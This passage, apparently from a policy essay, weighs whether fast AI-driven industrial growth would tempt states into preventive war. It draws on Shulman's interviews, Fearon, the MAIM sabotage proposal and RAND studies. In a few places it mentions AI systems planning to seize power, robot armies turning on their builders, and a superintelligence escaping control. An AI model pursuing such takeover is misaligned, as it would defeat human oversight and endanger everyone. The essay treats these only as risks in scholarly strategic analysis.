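He also points to living things. Cyanobacteria can double in as little as 12 hours and duckweed in a couple of days, and fruit flies can multiply a hundredfold within weeks. Wiblin objected that larger and more complicated organisms reproduce more slowly, which suggests that an economy that has to make computer chips would also grow more slowly. Shulman replied that large animals are slow partly because food is scarce. Chickens bred for farming and given unlimited food become enormous in six weeks. He added that each animal also has to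 learn everything afresh, whereas a trained AI can be copied. The biological cases show that no law of physics forbids fast doubling, but they are weak evidence about how soon engineers could achieve it with silicon and steel.

### The bottleneck objection

Shulman says most economists think growth of this kind is very unlikely. Their main argument is that whatever AI cannot improve will hold back the rest of the economy. Once food became cheap, for example, farming shrank to a small part of the economy, and further gains in farming hardly raised total output. Shulman answers that many of the proposed bottlenecks, such as management and marketing, are jobs that people do, so an AI that could do every human job would do those as well. He is right, but only because he assumes an AI with no important gaps. The objection is weaker for military purposes anyway, because a shortage of human waiters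 could slow the leader's economy without making the leader much less threatening to a rival.

Physical bottlenecks are a more serious problem. Chip factories take years to build, and Wiblin asked whether robots could speed this up much. Shulman said that TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, expand far more slowly than they could, because a firm that overbuilds before a slump may go bankrupt. They also have to find and train skilled staff. In an industrial explosion, he said, demand would be assured and AI would supply the skill, with human workers doing manual work under its direction until there were enough robots. He also thought local bans on construction would not stop the process, because some state would allow the building and become rich, and perhaps militarily dominant, as a result.

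Shulman concedes that some steps, such as growing a crystal or running certain experiments, may take a minimum amount of time. He thinks that simulation and running many experiments at once would avoid most of these delays, and he said he had not found a good candidate for a process that would stop fast growth.

Shulman's best industrial precedents, however, took much longer than a month to double in size. He cited companies such as Tesla and Amazon, which grew by 30 to 50 per cent a year while building factories and warehouses. Even at 50 per cent, doubling takes about 20 months. Wiblin doubted the comparison, since a growing company can take workers and equipment from the rest of the economy, which a whole economy cannot do. Shulman replied that Tesla had become a large part of world demand for its kind of battery, so it could not have been just diverting existing supplies. Removing the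 need to hire and train people would shorten the doubling time, but it is hard to say by how much, because nobody has yet run an industry without workers. Doubling in a year or two seems easier to defend than doubling every month.

### What a lead is worth

The difference matters a great deal to a state that is behind. If it follows the leader's path some months later, the leader's automated industry will be larger than its own by a factor of 2^(lag / doubling time). Shulman gives one such figure, 4,096 for twelve doublings in a year, and the rest follow from the same formula.

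| Lag behind the leader | Doubling every month | Every 2 months | Every 6 months | Every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 64 | 8 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 12 months | 4,096 | 64 | 4 | 2 |

A state a year behind the leader is in a hopeless position if automated industry doubles every month. If it doubles every year, that state has half as much automated industry as the leader, which is uncomfortable but not obviously fatal for a nuclear power.

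These factors compare only the automated industries, and a new one might start small. If the leader's automated industry began at a hundredth of the size of the laggard's ordinary industry, it would need almost seven doublings to catch up. Doubling every month, it would still be smaller after six months but about forty times as large after twelve. The laggard might therefore foresee this growth while it still had comparable forces.

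The doubling also cannot go on for long on Earth. Shulman puts human energy use at around 10 trillion watts and the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere at about 20,000 times that. An industry that began at today's total energy use could double only about eleven times before it needed a tenth of that sunlight. At that point the leader would have to stop or go into space, and a laggard with the same technology could catch up, unless the leader had already taken the resources the laggard needed.

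### Disarming a rival or outgrowing it

Shulman describes two ways the leader could become dominant. One is to disarm its rival by force. He told 80,000 Hours that a vastly larger industry could build thousands or tens of thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. It could also build tens of thousands of small drones to slip behind the rival's lines, find its nuclear weapons and sabotage them. The drones would have to act on their own, because billions of insect-sized machines could not each have a human operator, and an enemy might jam their radio links. Shulman also cites the 1991 Gulf War. He says the American-led coalition had a technological lead of only a few decades, but its smart weapons helped it inflict at least hundreds of times as many casualties as it suffered.

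He concludes that a war against a state one or two years behind "might be no contest". In his view, the laggard would lose its second-strike capability, and the leader might be able to disable its forces without suffering or causing many casualties. Wiblin remarked that this could make leaders more willing to attack, since they might have few of the usual moral qualms. NSC 68's moral case against preventive war depended partly on how terrible an atomic attack would be, so it would be weaker against a nearly bloodless attack.

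The leader could also dominate without attacking anyone. Most of the sunlight reaching Earth falls outside any state's territory, mainly on the oceans, and no state owns the asteroids or the Moon. A leader with self-copying machines could fill these places first. By the time other powers had the same technology, Shulman says, the leader's robots might already be on the Moon and all the asteroids, and the others would be too weak to remove them. The gap in industrial and military power could then be permanent. He mentions the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 as a possible obstacle, but his scenario assumes it would not block industrial expansion in space.

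Outgrowing a rival is the harder case for anyone who thinks states may use force only in self-defence, because the leader need not cross a border or threaten anyone. To stop the leader by force, the laggard would have to start a war, which would be preventive in the same sense as the war some Americans wanted in the 1940s.

### The case for early deals

Near the start of the interview, Wiblin suggested that if one bloc saw another about to build an economy 10 or 100 times larger than its own, it might regard this "almost as a hostile act", and that even the prospect could be highly destabilising. Shulman agreed that this was "one of the biggest sources of challenge" in negotiating over advanced AI. He said that states were already treating AI as a race, although it had not yet changed the balance of power, and pointed to American export controls on chips and to American and Chinese subsidies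 for their own chip industries.

Shulman argues that when nobody knows who will win the race, each bloc would probably dislike being helpless more than it would like to dominate, so there should be deals that all of them prefer to racing. He does not say whether the threatened bloc would attack, and neither part of the interview includes an estimate of how likely that is. He does not mention Russell's ultimatums, and von Neumann comes up only as the name of a computer architecture.

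Suppose each bloc values dominance at 50, helplessness at minus 100 and an agreed balance at 0. With even chances, racing is worth minus 25 to each, so both should prefer the balance. But a bloc that puts its chance of winning at 80 per cent values the race at 20 and will refuse an equal deal. Its rival, for whom the race is worth minus 70, would accept terms much worse than equality. A deal is still possible, but the rival would have to trust the leader to honour it after becoming unstoppable, which is the commitment problem again. Shulman therefore wants states to agree early and set up ways to verify and enforce the agreement before they need them, instead of starting "a mad scramble" once everyone can see what is at stake.

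Verification is the hardest part of this. In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong thought that states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but that compliance would be harder to check. AI research needs no rare materials, and a state that cheated in secret might become too strong to punish. In 2024 Shulman proposed that governments track the advanced chips used for AI, and warned that the system would take years to set up.

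Wiblin asked what would stop the leader from abandoning a deal as soon as it had a decisive advantage. Shulman answered that by then machines would do most of the fighting, so the deal would depend on whom the machines obeyed. If several states had jointly written the code and inspected the training data, they might build AI systems that would refuse to break the agreement and would report anyone who tried to reprogram them. Such systems would solve the commitment problem in a way that was not possible in 1946. But Shulman admits that the technical problems may be very difficult. In the second part of the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that exchanging source code is not enough, because people have hidden flaws in openly published software.

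Shulman calls a leader facing a laggard one of the really hard cases. The laggard lacks the skill to check the leader's system, and the leader may not want to hand it over because the system gives it bargaining power. Shulman suggests that the laggard's weaker AI could cross-examine the leader's stronger one under rules that make lying difficult, but he says this might bridge only part of the gap.

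America's allies have more bargaining power. Shulman's example is the Netherlands, because nobody can make the best chips without machines from the Dutch company ASML, and American export controls need Dutch cooperation. He thinks the Dutch should ask now for assurances, perhaps in a treaty, that the United States will share the benefits of AI and will not seize the oceans or space for itself. He also thinks they should develop enough AI of their own to check that the assurances are kept, and place staff in American data centres. A rival that the export controls are meant to weaken has less to offer. But Shulman says the leading AI effort depends on the "forbearance" of many parties as well as their help. That could include not attacking it, although he does not say so explicitly.

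### Slowing down

A deal could also slow the explosion. Shulman said even enthusiasts for growth might settle for an economy that doubles every year instead of every month. This would give governments time to deal with dangerous AI and new weapons. It would also make the laggard less afraid, because a six-month lead would then make the leader's economy 1.4 times as large as the laggard's instead of 64 times. But each bloc could use its fear of the others as a reason to go faster, so all the great powers would have to agree. He contrasted this with nuclear power, which a single country can give up without becoming helpless. He had "reasonable hope" that states would avoid the maximum speed, but doubted that they would hold growth back drastically.

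Shulman had made a similar case in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. He said that every government would gain from going through the intelligence explosion in a year or more instead of a few months if this averted a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. Good evidence that AI systems were planning to seize power would make cooperation easier, because each side would be more worried about the danger and more confident that the other side was worried too. He feared that cooperation would weaken as safety improved, because governments might treat a remaining risk of 1 per cent as zero. He also said that a major power left out of the expansion would be helpless, and that distrust could lead to "the kind of negative-sum thinking that has produced war before". He described this leading states to recklessly build robot armies that might turn on them, but he did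 not discuss a preventive attack.

Shulman did not sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest AI models. He told 80,000 Hours that a pause would do far more good later, when AI was close to automating AI research, and that an immediate voluntary pause would help whoever ignored it. He thought the best outcome might be an international agreement on the pace of progress during the most dangerous period. The next best might be a race between large blocs in which the leader was far enough ahead to spend six or twelve months on safety. He considered a close race between companies the worst outcome.

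A wide lead may well make the leader more careful. But if the number of machines doubles every month, a leader that spends six months of a twelve-month lead on safety still has 64 times as much automated industry as its rival. The laggard would have to trust that the leader was using the time only to make its AI safe. Shulman's second-best outcome may therefore be the one that gives a laggard the most reason to consider attacking.

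## Whether a state would attack to stop a rival's AI programme

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who studies the long-term effects of AI, argues in *AI takeoff and nuclear war* that very fast AI progress would make a nuclear war more likely. He starts from the political scientist James Fearon's list of reasons why rational states sometimes fight even though a deal would leave both better off. One is the commitment problem, which Cotton-Barratt thinks rapid progress would make worse. States mostly keep their promises today because they will have to deal with each other again and rivals can punish them for cheating, but a state that pulled far enough ahead would no longer have to fear punishment.

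Another reason is private information, because faster research would probably give each state more secrets about its own weapons. A state that wrongly believed a rival was about to become unbeatable might start a needless war. Cotton-Barratt also worries that leaders will miss a possible peaceful settlement because they misunderstand a fast-changing situation or hold out for terms they mistakenly think are fair. He thinks this is easier to prevent than a true commitment problem, and recommends early agreements to share power over AI as well as its benefits.

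Fearon himself doubts that a lead in AI would put a nuclear-armed rival at the leading state's mercy. If he is right, the rival has much less reason to attack.

### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Fearon makes his case in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear state, the state leading in AI would have to destroy its rival's submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody can rehearse them against the real enemy, so Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent AI could reliably estimate the odds of success. The lagging state could make the attack harder without advanced AI by building decoys, choosing its moves at random, disconnecting its control systems from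 outside networks, or smuggling warheads into the leading state in advance. Russia could keep missile submarines in Lake Baikal, where no enemy submarine could follow them.

Fearon also rejects the idea that faster growth would bring military dominance. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

Shulman suggested that tens of thousands of small drones could find and sabotage a rival's nuclear weapons. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Oscar Delaney thinks such an attack would be unlikely to succeed completely and might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, were similarly sceptical in a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000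 Hours. Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar and modern boats are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single boat could ruin the attack.

These arguments are convincing against a surprise attack by a state with a modest lead. They are less convincing if the leader's industry is thousands of times larger than the laggard's, because it could then build far more sensors and interceptors than anyone has had to evade before. But Winter-Levy pointed out that rivals would see a state filling the ocean with sensors or building huge missile defences, and would have time to respond. He was more worried about software that finds mobile launchers in data a state already collects, because rivals might not know the software existed. If AI improved faster than rivals could adapt, there could be dangerous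 periods when their weapons were vulnerable.

A state ahead in AI would need to be nearly certain of success before trying to disarm a nuclear power, while a state that had fallen behind might panic if it merely doubted that its weapons would survive. Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends less on what AI can do than on what leaders believe it can do. So even if Fearon is right about the technology, he may be wrong to expect calm.

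If he is right about both, then by Goldstein and Salib's (2025) argument in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, the winner of the AI race would not rule the world, because rivals could still protect their own territory. But they argue that it could win proxy wars and expand where a nuclear threat is not credible. They doubt, for example, that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A nuclear threat would probably not be credible over the unclaimed oceans and asteroids in Shulman's scenario either, since few governments would risk their cities to stop robots from landing on an asteroid. A country that lost the race could therefore keep its independence and still fall permanently behind.

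Goldstein and Salib expect that if AI threatened nuclear arsenals, states would take desperate measures to protect them. States might let more people order a launch, or build systems that launch automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the order. A weak state might threaten to set off a hidden stockpile and cause a nuclear winter. Like the build-up that NSC 68 recommended, these measures give a declining state an alternative to fighting now, but they make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

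### Sabotage as a deterrent

In March 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn its lead into permanent dominance, and that most large AI projects are easy to sabotage. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

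Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the proposal against its critics. States would signal in advance what would provoke them and respond in steps, each serving as a warning before the next. They would use spying and covert cyberattacks early, and openly attack data centres or their power supply much later. The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the threat of sabotage would hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, while states set up inspections that the same threat would help to enforce.

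They regard such sabotage as self-defence because they think a bid for total dominance is itself coercive and could count as an act of war. General Anderson argued much the same in the 1940s when he said that building a force to destroy America was already an act of war. By the usual definitions, though, sabotaging a rival's AI is preventive, since a state building a superintelligence may have no plan to attack anyone. It would also usually kill far fewer people than the atomic attacks of Anderson's day, which makes it easier to justify and more tempting.

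Critics doubt that states could know enough about each other's progress to decide when to act. Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, finds it hard to imagine intelligence reliable enough to justify starting a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal, and that inspections would help. Delaney expects that China could follow American projects fairly well by spying, but thinks it may still misjudge what the technology will do.

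It is also unclear which step would provoke an attack. Delaney points out that the leading state could enlarge its data centres and training runs in steps too small to seem worth a crisis. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can still deter. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. But everyone would notice if the power grid failed, while outsiders could easily miss a rise in the share of research done by AI from 80 to 95 per cent, which might matter more.

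The critics disagree with Hendrycks and Khoja about whether attacks would work. Mazarr says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think much less might be enough. They say the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to bury easily, security at most AI companies is poor, and states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Delaney agrees that computing power is concentrated and fairly easy to attack for now, but notes that a determined leader could move to hardened facilities or spread its training across many sites. Sabotage therefore looks feasible for slowing a programme, at least at first, but much less reliable for stopping one.

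Using sabotage as a threat has a more basic problem. Mazarr and two colleagues argued that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in or suffers the attack, so it may as well keep going. This objection is strong, because a leader who sees a 30 per cent chance of getting through may well take it if the only penalty for failure is losing the investment. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would still push a leader towards safer methods and force spending on protection. That is plausible, but it is a smaller benefit than deterring the bid altogether.

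Delaney splits the theory into three claims and gives each a probability. He puts a 70 per cent chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If so, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If they do, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three claims hold. The same numbers give about a 17 per cent chance that China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down. These are one analyst's guesses, but the second figure deserves as much attention as the first. Russell's ultimatum was weak in the same way, because its result also depended on how the other side would answer.

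### RAND's estimate

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) worked through three scenarios for RAND and concluded that the probability of preventive war was low in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to start such a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining a monopoly.

Their analysis rests on four variables, which Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from the final report: the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The last includes the fear that a stronger rival will make extreme demands without going to war.

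Given these variables, a monopolist might be more tempted to attack than a laggard. It would already have AGI to help it plan the attack and defend against retaliation, so the attack would be more likely to work and might do the monopolist less harm. It would also know from experience how valuable AGI was. A laggard would have to attack a stronger state on the basis of a forecast, and it has other options. Mueller suggests that China might let the United States reach AGI first, steal what it could, and try to put the technology to use faster. A laggard that expected this plan to work would not want to destroy the programme it hoped to copy.

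The low estimate is less reassuring in Shulman's scenario. RAND found an attack most likely if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the changes to come fast and the first state's advantage to last. Shulman's scenario has all of these features. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, notes that explaining to governments how powerful AI may become could make them more likely to attack each other over it.

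A preventive attack, such as a cyberattack on a data centre, could also take place without starting a war. The abstract of the retitled report, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, still describes war as unlikely, but it now compares preventive attacks to preserve a monopoly with preventive attacks to stop a rival from gaining one. RAND's conclusion that war is unlikely is therefore compatible with Delaney's numbers, which imply a 42 per cent chance of Chinese attacks that cause a serious delay.

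RAND and the supporters of MAIM give conflicting advice about protecting data centres. The RAND report recommends spreading them out, hardening them and building spares, so that an attack achieves less. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience over restricting the pace of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja want projects to stay visible and vulnerable, and warn that rivals could see hardening as a drastic escalation. Data centres that are already well protected are poor targets, but starting to protect them gives the laggard a reason to strike before the work is finished.

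### The atomic and AI cases compared

The main differences between the two cases are in the table below.

| | Atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949 | Laggard facing an AI leader |
|---|---|---|
| Possible attacker | The leader, to keep its monopoly | Mainly the laggard, to prevent one |
| Target's nuclear weapons | None | Possibly a large arsenal |
| Warning time | About four years | Perhaps months to a few years |
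| Visibility | Secret plants in a closed country | Large data centres, but hidden progress inside them |
| What a strike would destroy | Atomic plants, or much of the war economy | Data centres, chip factories or power supplies |
| Likely delay | Unknown, since the scientists would probably survive | Months to years, if copies of the AI survive |

The American atomic monopoly is closer to the case that Burdette and Demelash consider more dangerous, in which the leading state attacks to keep its monopoly. The United States had that motive and did not strike, which is mildly encouraging about how future AI leaders would behave. The episode is weaker evidence about whether a state that is behind would attack, because the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs in those years to use against the American programme.

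Finding the target would be much easier now. American planners did not know where all the Soviet atomic plants were, whereas a large data centre is hard to hide. Knowing when to attack may be harder. An American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet test in 1949, but an AI system that begins to improve itself releases no such debris. The state that was behind would also have to act early, while its forces could still match the leader's, when the evidence of an industrial explosion would be weakest.

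The value of a delay depends on how fast the leader is growing. Suppose a strike sets back a leader with a twelve-month lead by six months. If automated industry doubles every month, the leader will still have 64 times as much as the laggard, which will still be helpless. If it doubles every year, the leader had only twice as much before the strike, and the strike would gain too little to justify a war. A single strike therefore makes most sense if the delay is about as long as the lead, or if it gives the two sides time to reach a deal. Otherwise the laggard would have to keep attacking, and the risk of escalation would grow each time.

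The loss threshold from the 1940s example also applies to the laggard. Suppose two states now share a prize worth 100 equally, and the laggard expects its share to fall from 50 to 10 if the leader's programme continues. Suppose an attack has a 30 per cent chance of preserving the balance, since it must both succeed and delay the leader for long enough. The attack's expected benefit to the laggard is 0.3 × 40 = 12. If the laggard would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, attacking makes sense only if it raises the chance of one by less than 1.2 percentage points, even if the attack causes the laggard no other losses.

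The laggard would accept much more risk if it expected something worse than a small share, such as conquest or a superintelligence that nobody controls. If it values that future at minus 400, the attack is worth 0.3 × 450 = 135, and the laggard could accept up to 13.5 percentage points of added risk. The numbers are invented, but they show why the dispute over nuclear deterrence matters so much. A laggard that trusts its nuclear weapons to prevent conquest has little reason to expect minus 400 from the leader, though it may still fear an AI that escapes the leader's control.

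### Early deals between the United States and China

A leader could also make waiting more attractive by offering the laggard a deal it can trust. Shulman wanted states to start on such deals before anyone knew who would win. A more recent RAND study, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), models the race as a series of games. It finds that rivals may have reason to cooperate on nonproliferation once the model includes risks that build up for everyone, such as misuse or AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

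The United States and China have at least begun to discuss the risks of AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The agreement Biden and Xi reached in Lima rules out the automatic launch systems that Goldstein and Salib fear, if both governments keep to it. But it does not limit AI development or let either government inspect the other's projects, and a state that was behind would need limits or inspections of that kind before it could safely wait rather than attack. The Baruch Plan included detailed proposals for inspection, but the Soviet Union did not agree to it.
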